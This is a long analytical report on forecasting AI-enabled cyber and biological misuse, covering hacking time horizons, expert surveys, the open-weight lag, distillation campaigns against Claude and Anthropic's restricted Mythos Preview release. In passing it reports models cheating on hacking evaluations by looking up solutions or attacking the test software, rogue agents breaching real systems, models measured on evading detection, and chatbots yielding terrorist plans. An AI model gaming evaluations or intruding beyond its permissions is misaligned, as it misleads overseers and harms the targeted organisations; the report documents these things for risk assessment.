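The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more. A model with an 80% chance of solving each one would solve all six on a single try about 26% of the time, so one perfect round is weak evidence of a much higher success rate. Mythos Preview solved them on every attempt, which largely rules out luck. But repeated attempts can't show whether these six are typical of long hacking tasks, and a different six might have been much harder. Once a model solves everything in the suite, researchers also can't use it to find the task length at which the model would start to fail.

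Small errors in the doubling time also lead to large differences in forecasts within a few years. AISI checked its 4.7-month estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and got values between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Over one year, the forecasts are close, with horizons growing 7.6-fold at the shortest doubling time and 5.3-fold at the longest. Over the three years to the end of 2029, horizons grow about 440-fold or about 150-fold. This range also assumes that progress stays exponential, which AISI says is neither a prediction nor a law.

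Cheating can instead inflate measured ability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model tested for cheating sometimes tried it in hacking tests, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that ran the test. If nobody notices a successful attempt, the model gets credit for a task it did not really solve. AISI reviews its test records by hand and believes no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. But cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Cheating is unlikely to explain the broad trend, which several groups found with different tasks, but it makes any single surprising result less certain.

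The biggest omission is a defender who responds. Zero Energy had automated security software, but no person or AI watched for intruders and cut them off. Suppose a security team has a 5% chance of noticing each step of an attack (an invented figure). A model that always completes a 32-step attack when nobody is watching would then go unnoticed only 19% of the time, and could fail the other 81%.

Models may also improve more slowly at evading detection than at other skills, and a single time horizon can obscure this difference. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities, compared that model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85%. It scored 52% on evading detection, up from 51%.

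Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. The same model later solved Zero Energy, which Zorz also calls hardened, so "hardened" evidently covers very different levels of security. A norm that takes effect when models can defeat "hardened" systems would need to specify which protections count. Sperisen and colleagues point out that these tests also leave out defenders' use of AI. Improvements in attack capabilities therefore do not show that successful attacks will rise at the same rate.

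Predicting when a model will have a dangerous ability is not enough to predict when someone will use it in an attack. A time horizon helps to estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds, but gives almost no information about how many people will try. That depends on who can get the model, how well its safeguards work, what attackers want, and how soon similar abilities appear in open-weight models.

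An attack can happen before a model is able to do a day's hacking alone. Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign in the month that Sonnet 4.5 came out with its 16-minute horizon. A campaign against about 30 organisations involves far more than 16 minutes of expert work, but the operators' software had split it into short tasks, and people approved the important steps. Peters noted that such incidents are consistent with models that could do only short tasks and often failed. A norm that took effect only when a model could do a day's hacking alone would not yet have applied to this campaign.

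### Why biology has no comparable curve

No one has published a similar curve for biological misuse, and the method is hard to apply there. A computer can run a hacking task hundreds of times and check immediately whether the model got in. Making a virus takes days or weeks of physical work, and someone has to examine the result. Time is also a poor measure of difficulty in a laboratory, because a three-day experiment may need only an hour of work, with the rest spent waiting for cells to grow.

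Researchers therefore mostly measure biological ability with test scores. In AISI's December 2025 review of trends, people with doctorates or similar experience averaged 38% on its biology questions, and the best models scored far higher. But scores are capped at 100%, so a score that has risen from 40% to 80% can't double again, even if later models become much more useful to an attacker. AISI also says that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory support a trained researcher can give.

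More computing power may also help less in biology. AISI found that larger computing budgets helped most where a model could check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. When a model suggests a fix for a failed experiment, the result may take days to reach it, or may never reach it.

The most relevant trend is how much each new generation of models helps novices in a real laboratory. Measuring it would require repeating a trial like Active Site's with several generations. That trial was large and slow, and its results still left open whether one group of models helped people or slightly hindered them. Several results that uncertain could fit almost any trend, or no trend at all.

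A time horizon would be easier to measure for the parts of biology that people do on computers. In October 2026, AISI described tests of whether AI agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If researchers had enough tasks like these, and enough experts to time on them, they could estimate how quickly the time horizon doubles. That estimate would help predict when agents can operate or recreate design tools without a specialist, but not when someone could turn a design into a working pathogen.

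## Expert forecasts and how well they have held up

Biology has no capability trend to extend, so the best-known estimates of biological risk come from surveys. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such survey. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments.

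### The risk of a human-caused epidemic

The institute asked participants to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. It then asked them to estimate it again, supposing that AI had reached a certain ability. The table gives the median expert's answers.

| Supposition | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 3% |
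| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus, but strict countermeasures are in force | 0.4% | 4% |

The last column shows the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years, calculated as 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, where p is the yearly risk, assumed to stay constant.

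In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the yearly risk, and the countermeasures remove 0.85, or about 89% of the increase. But the countermeasures would be hard to put in place. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, frontier models would have to stay closed, so that nobody could download them. Developers would also have to stop users from getting around models' refusals, and major economies would have to make DNA companies screen both orders and customers. The 0.4% forecast therefore assumes much stricter rules than today's.

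An increase in annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5% adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, because each epidemic in the question kills at least 100,000 people. Not all of those deaths would come from attacks. In a later survey by the institute, "human-caused" also covered accidents such as laboratory leaks.

The 77 participants in that later survey disagreed widely about the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter of participants put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The average is more useful than the median for estimating expected deaths, and a few high answers pull it up. If three forecasters say 0.005%, 0.3% and 1%, their median is 0.3% but their average is 0.44%.

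### Why the baseline is so uncertain

Some of this disagreement is about which past cases to count. Williams describes an earlier tournament, in 2022, in which the institute had 169 people forecast and debate catastrophic risks. No non-state group is suspected of having killed 1,000 people with a biological weapon. Most forecasters counted only successful attacks, so they started from a rate of zero for such groups. Others wanted to include failed attempts, or cases in which a group would have used a biological weapon if it could have obtained one. The last kind of case matters most for AI, because a model might help people who want such a weapon but cannot make one.

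Accidents are no easier to count, because scientists still dispute whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory. One human-caused pandemic in the eighty years since the Second World War would be a rate of 1.25% a year, four times the experts' baseline. If Covid-19 had a natural origin, the count might be zero.

Forecasters in the tournament also disagreed about motive. Many doubted that anyone would choose a weapon they could not aim when guns and explosives are easier to get. Others answered that a group wanting to kill everyone would not care about aim, and that new technology would let more people make dangerous pathogens.

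In the tournament, seven biorisk experts put the chance that pathogens would cause human extinction by 2100 at 1.01%, about 84 times the 0.012% given by 77 superforecasters. Neither figure deserves much trust. The expert sample was very small, and the institute had recruited experts partly through organisations that study existential risk. The superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within a short time. When the institute asked about particular routes to disaster, such as laboratory leaks and biological weapons, the groups gave fairly similar answers, so the experts may have been worried about something that those questions left out.

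### The virology test came true early

Most experts in the 2025 study expected the AI abilities it described to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but one arrived sooner. Most participants expected AI to beat the best of five teams of virologists only after 2030, yet OpenAI's o3 model could already match a top-performing team by April 2025. The institute thinks AI has probably also reached a second ability, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

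Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk for 2028 is now about 1.5%. But in the institute's later survey, run after o3's result was public, the median forecast was still 0.3%. The two surveys are hard to compare because they had different participants, with a larger share of superforecasters in the later one, and developers had added safeguards in the meantime. Still, the fivefold increase may have been a guess about a hypothetical result that people did not stand by once the result was real. If so, governments should be wary of using such conditional forecasts to decide which test result should trigger a rule.

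### The laboratory trial came out lower than forecast

The institute ran the later survey to test forecasts against the Active Site trial of laboratory novices. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the median forecasts with the share of novices who completed all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
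|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Chance could account for some of the error. Five of the 76 people without AI succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 15%, so the forecast of 12% was not clearly wrong. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. The forecast of 27% for this group was much too high, and the superforecasters' 16% was probably too high.

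The virologists were the furthest off, mainly because they overestimated what a beginner can do with an ordinary internet connection, perhaps because the procedures had long been easy for them. They thought AI would make success only about 1.3 times as likely, while the superforecasters thought it would double the odds.

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant and came from a single trial, so they do not establish that superforecasters are the best people to ask. The superforecasters in the 2025 study had also expected AI to take until 2030 to reach the abilities in question. Forecasters who tend to expect little change look much more skilful when little happens than when a lot does.

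Three months after the first round, 65 of the forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's result. Their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. The change was modest, given that the result had surprised most of them, but reasonable given the trial's limits.

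The institute also asked what future trial results would cause more alarm. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecast would be 0.7%. If half of novices succeeded, it would be 1.3%, close to the 1.25% that experts in the earlier study forecast if half of non-experts could make influenza virus. The two surveys produced fairly similar estimates of the danger from a given level of novice skill. Forecasters have been much worse at predicting what AI will be able to do and when.

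The forecasters now expect slow progress in the laboratory, with 7% of novices who use AI succeeding in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected, since newer models may no longer give the wrong advice that held novices back in 2025.

### Major harm events and cybercrime

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a recurring survey on AI risks in general, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of its ninth wave, from May and June 2026. One question was about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and members of the public 35%.

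Both expert groups thought that if such an event ever happens, there is a 25% chance it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance it happens by 2035. For the experts, this implies an overall chance of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. The implied risk is roughly 3–4% a year until 2031, 5% a year for the next four years and 4% a year after that. So the panel expects some risk in the next few years but does not expect it to be concentrated there.

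Much of this risk does not involve misuse. Forecasters most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They mentioned transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often. Cyberattacks and weapons are the clearest cases of misuse, but the institute's summary does not give their share of the 62%. The figure is therefore best read as an upper limit on the panel's estimate for misuse.

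The financial threshold is also very high. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* estimates that NotPetya, a self-spreading program that was plausibly the costliest cyberattack ever, caused about $10 billion in damage in 2017. GovAI thinks a worst-case version could have caused about $100 billion. An attack ten times as costly as NotPetya would only just meet the threshold, so we can infer little from the panel's forecast about very costly attacks that fall below it.

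LEAP's forecasts of cybercrime are easier to check, because the FBI publishes losses every year. The panel gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The last column of the table shows what reported losses would be if they kept growing as they did between 2022 and 2025, when they rose from $10.3 billion to nearly $21 billion, or about 27% a year. It is not a forecast by the panel.

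| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Recent growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

Even with rapid AI progress, the median expert expects losses to grow more slowly than they have recently. That may be right, since few things double every three years for long. But many of the same experts named AI-enabled deception as a main cause of future losses, and those who forecast high losses argued that AI favours attackers, so one might expect growth to speed up instead. The experts did allow for this, giving a one-in-four chance that losses reach $93 billion or more in 2031 if AI progress is rapid. The FBI's total for 2026 will be the first real test of these forecasts.

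These totals cover all reported cybercrime, so even an accurate forecast would not show how much AI had added. The panel comes closest to estimating AI's contribution in the $24 billion gap between the slow and rapid forecasts for 2031.

LEAP forecasts state surveillance only indirectly. Assuming rapid AI progress, its experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Those who expected more democracies to become authoritarian argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression.

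### Surveys that cannot all be right

Other forecasters give far higher probabilities of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the survey, the experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if current trends continue. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that the forecasts run to 2030 and that cyberattacks and weapons development are among the five risks with the highest probabilities.

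| Forecasters | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2031 | About 16% |
| LEAP experts | Death of more than 10% of humanity | By 2030 | 0.08% with slow AI progress, 1% with rapid |
| Saeri and colleagues' experts | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or vast intangible harm | By 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |
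| Metaculus users | AI malfunction that causes 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage | Before 2032 | 40% |

If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. The risks surely overlap, which lowers the total, but the survey's highest estimate for a single risk, AI with dangerous capabilities, is 21.5%. That is higher than the probability LEAP's experts gave to all AI-driven events by 2031, even though LEAP's threshold was only 50 deaths. Metaculus users also gave a higher probability than LEAP's experts did, to an event with stricter criteria.

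The wording may explain part of the gap. "Vast intangible harm" could include damage to democracy or to public trust, which LEAP's harm question left out. People also tend to give a higher total probability when asked about many dangers separately than when asked about all of them at once. Anyone arguing about norms can find a survey with a high or low estimate to support their case.

Forecasts are also hard to interpret when they include assumptions about policy. Some LEAP participants gave a low chance of a global catastrophe because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. A government that took their low estimate as a reason not to make rules would be misreading it, because the estimate assumes the rules will be made. Williams points out the same weakness in the 2022 tournament and suggests asking for separate forecasts under different policies. The 2025 biology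 study did this, so its figures are more useful for choosing between policies, even if they are too high or too low overall.

### Predictions about the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone badly wrong and work out how it could have happened. Stephen Casper and colleagues do this for terrorism in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Belfer Center, October 2026). They look for mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could contribute to an attack, and make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI may occur.

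Casper set out the main ideas in an interview that Pazzanese published as *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). A major event is one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, similar to thresholds in some AI laws. Casper thinks the likely kinds of attack are those that developers and government institutes already test for, mainly biological, chemical and cyber. He also expects attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

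These predictions concern how an attack would happen, not whether or when, so they are more useful for deciding where to put safeguards than how soon to add them. The prediction about models is also hard to disprove, because after an attack with a closed model almost everyone would call that model's safeguards poor. Testing it would require defining "poor" beforehand, for example as failing to block a particular set of attempts to get dangerous help.

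Some evidence already suggests that closed models would qualify. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published a report on 18 November 2026 in which its staff had got workable terrorist plots from all four chatbots they tried: Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. Juelich (2026) says in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that the plans included mass-casualty bombings and strikes on the electrical grid. Former members of Boko Haram told Juelich, who also worked on the pre-mortem, that the group had begun using AI years ago.

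The predictions cover only cyber, biological and chemical attacks, so they exclude both the bombing plans and the Delhi bombing of November 2025. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) links the Delhi bombing to an al-Qaeda-aligned cell that had used ChatGPT. A chatbot-assisted conventional bombing that killed more than 50 people would be large enough to count as major, but it would not be the kind of attack Casper and colleagues are forecasting. CSIS expects propaganda and recruitment to be among the most important terrorist uses of AI, and these would never meet a threshold based on deaths in a single event.

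The Binance theft was worth about six times the $1 billion threshold, but it was a robbery, and nobody has established how much AI contributed. Disputes about motive and AI's contribution could make it hard to agree whether the first major event has happened.

### The record of older forecasts

Forecasts made several years ago are easier to judge. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), written by 26 researchers, examined what attackers might do with AI over roughly the next five years. One of them, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about biological risk in July 2023. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published assessments of AI's effect on hacking in January 2024 and May 2025. Metaculus users forecast two possible disasters, one in a question by dschwarz and will_aldred (2023).

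| Forecast | Date made | Horizon | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will make attacks cheaper, so more people will attack more targets (Brundage and colleagues) | February 2018 | About 5 years | Right, but most of the evidence is from after 2023 |
| Substantial risk that AI will enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks (Amodei) | July 2023 | 2–3 years | No known attack; mixed evidence on ability |
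| AI will increase the number and impact of cyberattacks, mostly by improving known methods (NCSC) | January 2024 | To 2025 | Right about known methods; effect on numbers unmeasured |
| Fully automated advanced cyberattacks are unlikely, and skilled people will stay involved (NCSC) | May 2025 | Before 2027 | People still set the goals, but often need little skill |
| Major cyberattack using language models, 0.4% (Metaculus) | 2023 question | Before 2025 | Did not happen |
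| AI-related infrastructure disaster, about 1% (dschwarz and will_aldred) | 2023 question | Before 2025 | Did not happen |
| AI will beat the best virology team only after 2030 (most participants in the study by Williams and colleagues) | By early 2025 | After 2030 | AI matched a top group by April 2025 |
| 27% of novices will complete the core laboratory tasks with AI (median in the survey by Parry and colleagues) | 2025 | Mid-2025 trial | 5.2% |

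Brundage and colleagues were right that AI would make labour cheaper for attackers, as it has in both Anthropic's hacking cases and the scam compounds. But Anthropic did not detect the first AI-orchestrated espionage campaign until September 2025, more than seven years after the forecast. A government that had prepared on a five-year schedule would have been early, which is less harmful than being late as long as its rules did not depend on details of 2018 technology.

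Amodei's warning is hard to score because a "substantial risk" can exist without anything happening. Within his period, models outscored virologists on a demanding test, and several developers could no longer rule out that their models would help novices. Both developments support his warning, although the laboratory trial counts against it.

The NCSC's 2025 forecast has become outdated fastest. It still holds in the narrow sense that people choose the goals of malicious operations. But criminals now leave most of a break-in to a model without understanding the victim's network, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network by itself. Pazzanese also reports that rogue agents from four AI companies breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026. Those breaches were not misuse, but they show that an intrusion can succeed against real systems without a person directing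 it.

The two correct Metaculus forecasts are weak evidence of forecasting skill, because the percentages appear to be the final ones, from when the deadline was near and the answer was almost certain. A later deadline might also have changed the answer to the question on cyberattacks, since Anthropic detected the Chinese campaign less than nine months after that question closed. It is debatable whether the campaign would have counted as "major", because the group broke into only a handful of its targets.

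Small differences in wording can also affect how other questions resolve. LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This was close to what the question described, but it did not count because the models had already been released.

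Political reactions have sometimes been slower than forecasters expected. State of AI, a yearly review of the field, predicted that an attack using deepfakes or AI agents would lead to an emergency debate at the United Nations or NATO. It marked the prediction as unmet after Anthropic disclosed the Chinese campaign, which led to letters from members of Congress and briefings for agencies but no emergency session.

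### Test scores and practical uplift

Forecasters' two clearest errors in biology were underestimating how soon AI would pass the virology test and overestimating how much it would help novices in a laboratory. AI passed the test at least five years before most of them expected. The same people could easily make both mistakes, because someone who thinks that a high score requires practical skill will expect the score to come late, and will then expect a lot from a model that achieves it.

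In hacking, by contrast, models beat AISI's forecasts and practical use also came early. An unexpectedly high score is a better warning of attacks in hacking than in biology, because a model can carry out most of a break-in itself but usually needs a person to do laboratory work.

Most of the evidence that practical uplift comes later in biology is from the Active Site trial. The trial is good evidence that the virology score did not bring an immediate jump in what novices could do, but it cannot show whether the delay will last ten years or had already ended by late 2026.

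## How long dangerous capabilities stay in few hands

A dangerous new ability usually appears first in a model that one company controls. The company's safeguards lose much of their value once someone releases a comparable model without them. In hacking, such a release has recently come about four to seven months after the first model.

### How a capability spreads

The best model costs more to build each year, but the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly once someone has reached it. The policy researcher Helen Toner says in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that an ability which needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to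 watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

As costs fall, more developers can build models with dangerous capabilities, and some of them publish the weights. An open-weight model can attract attackers even if it is weaker than the best closed model, because no provider is monitoring how they use it. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the risk of exposure had discouraged attackers from using frontier models. They can run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, privately on eight high-end chips.

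A developer can also copy abilities from a rival through distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher". The developer needs only access to the teacher, which it can buy or get by fraud. Stealing the teacher's files would be faster, since the thief would have the model itself at once. Stolen passwords and resold accounts let people use a model, but only until its provider notices.

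*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models these routes as independent, each with a constant chance per year of delivering the ability, so their yearly rates add up. As an invented example, suppose each of four routes alone would take four years on average. The first to deliver would then take one year on average, and completely blocking one route would extend this only to one year and four months. But the routes are connected, because distillation also makes training cheaper and the resulting model may be open-weight. Blocking distillation could therefore add more delay than the example suggests.

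### Measuring the open-weight lag

The open-weight lag is how long a capability takes to appear in an open-weight model after it first appears in a frontier model. Researchers estimate it by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight model and counting the months between their releases.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. This four-month lag held at all four difficulty levels. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. In AISI's earlier internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September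 2025 lagged by six to ten months.

Other groups get similar figures. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that Lyptus Research found a lag of about 5.7 months on its 291 hacking tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives an estimate from the research group Epoch AI for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag in hacking |
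|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models from January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Open models in its study | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026, three new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

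The last row shows the time from the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June to November, when the Chinese company Moonshot published the files of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In July, AISI had warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. AISI now says that the lag has "broadly held".

These figures describe the best open-weight models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on AISI's short tasks but further behind on the simulated network, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not the best at hacking in its time. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

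The danger can change even if the lag stays the same. Lyptus's lag equals its estimate of the doubling time for task length since 2024, so on its figures open-weight models can do tasks about half as long as the best closed models can. If the doubling time halved while the lag stayed the same, they could do tasks only a quarter as long. They would be further behind the frontier, but their abilities would be growing faster than before.

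Estimates for AI in general are similar: AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months. Biology has no comparable series of measurements. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes one comparison from August 2025, when OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on practical biology questions. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. That suggests a short lag on written tests, but such scores have poorly predicted how much a model helps someone in a laboratory.

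The lag also differs from the time until attackers can use an ability. Commey counts access from when a particular group can use an adequate substitute, which may require expensive hardware as well as the model's files, so the delay can be longer than the lag. It can also be shorter, because better software can get more out of models that are already public. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites a system that greatly improved an open-weight model's hacking by automatically searching for better software to run around it.

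At list prices, a full-length run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker can make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, which may make up for some of the difference in skill.

### How Chinese developers copied Claude

In September 2026 Anthropic described the largest distillation campaign it had measured, which it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, an average of about 1.6 million a day. At its peak the campaign used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one large group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

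Alibaba mainly wanted Claude's written reasoning, so its software added the same instruction to each request, which made Claude write out its reasoning in full. Alibaba then turned the transcripts into training data for three versions of its Qwen model. Anthropic attributes smaller campaigns to other Chinese developers, including one by Moonshot with 23 million exchanges over the same three months and one by DeepSeek with 12.1 million in 14 days. Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

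Copying a model's general reasoning can also copy dangerous abilities. Anthropic found that distillation can help a student model gain abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. The teacher model's safeguards do not carry over. But Anthropic competes with these companies and does not say how much worse their models would have been without Claude. The number of exchanges indicates how much effort they made but does not measure how many months they saved.

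One case suggests that safeguards can slow copying. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model. It gave up after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and a model from another American company because it thought their protections were weaker. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it had not released publicly. Restricting access to a model therefore makes copying harder, although rivals can still develop the same abilities themselves.

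### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it judged that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model so capable at hacking. Instead, it gave access to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

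The partners used the model to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. A partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

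Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. The model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Human reviewers checked 1,752 of them and found that 91% were real and 62% were serious. If the rest are similar, about 3,900 of the reports describe serious flaws.

Repairs were much slower. The software's maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or 14%. That figure was low partly because many reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some fixes. But maintainers, many of them volunteers, were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies repairing their own code moved faster, fixing more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a public model, Claude Opus 4.7.

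On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. The larger programme still left out nearly all of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers that Anthropic estimated would probably need such tools.

Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and the first appeared in about three weeks. According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), AISI published results on 30 April in which a second developer's model scored 71.4% on expert-level hacking tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. That model was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its release ended Anthropic's lead but did not make the capability available to everyone, because GPT-5.5 was also a closed model whose use OpenAI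 could control.

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, followed Mythos Preview by about five months. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, says that it reached the same level and that its weights had been public for over a month when he first wrote about it, a few weeks before the end of October. Epoch AI puts the lag at six to seven months, which suggests that GLM-5.3 may have been slightly weaker than Mythos Preview.

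Lambert had seen little public evidence of new harm in that first month. He concluded that if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no disaster. His conclusion doesn't follow, because by September defenders had been using Mythos Preview for five months. We would expect a quiet September whether the danger had been exaggerated or the defenders' head start had worked.

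The quiet ended in October, when researchers disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software that people called the month "Black October". Lambert now says that "fine" may have been the wrong word, though he largely stands by his view. A rise in disclosures can mean that defenders are finding more flaws, rather than that attacks are increasing. Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from a Firefox user's computer, but an attacker would still have to get victims to visit it.

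### Using the time for defence

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a dangerous ability first appearing in a frontier model and becoming widely available. The first appearance shows what bad actors will soon be able to do. Society should use the buffer to prepare, since trying to prevent the ability's spread permanently would require ever more intrusive controls and still fail.

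Much of that preparation doesn't need AI. Toner suggests preparing for hacking by helping operators of critical infrastructure improve their security and by planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. The suggestions for biological attacks include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and preparing to produce vaccines quickly.

Toner supports two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the spread of an ability for a while, for example by keeping new frontier models closed. Researchers can also forecast an ability before it arrives, so that preparation starts sooner. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. That judgement may have been premature, because the Active Site trial later found that models gave less practical help than many experts had expected. Even so, the suggested defences would also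 help against natural epidemics.

OpenAI calls much the same period the "defender's window", defined in *The defender's window is closing* as the head start that defenders with frontier models have over attackers with open-weight ones. OpenAI's advice is narrower than Toner's and mostly concerns companies using AI agents to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Brockman, in *The Defender's Window*, recommends starting with systems exposed to the internet and working through known flaws. OpenAI sells such tools, though it has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers.

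OpenAI's experience shows how much organisation this takes. The company mobilised more than 250 people to check its systems and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. It found that 37% of reported flaws were duplicates, and that some fixes its engineers had approved had not yet reached all the machines that needed them.

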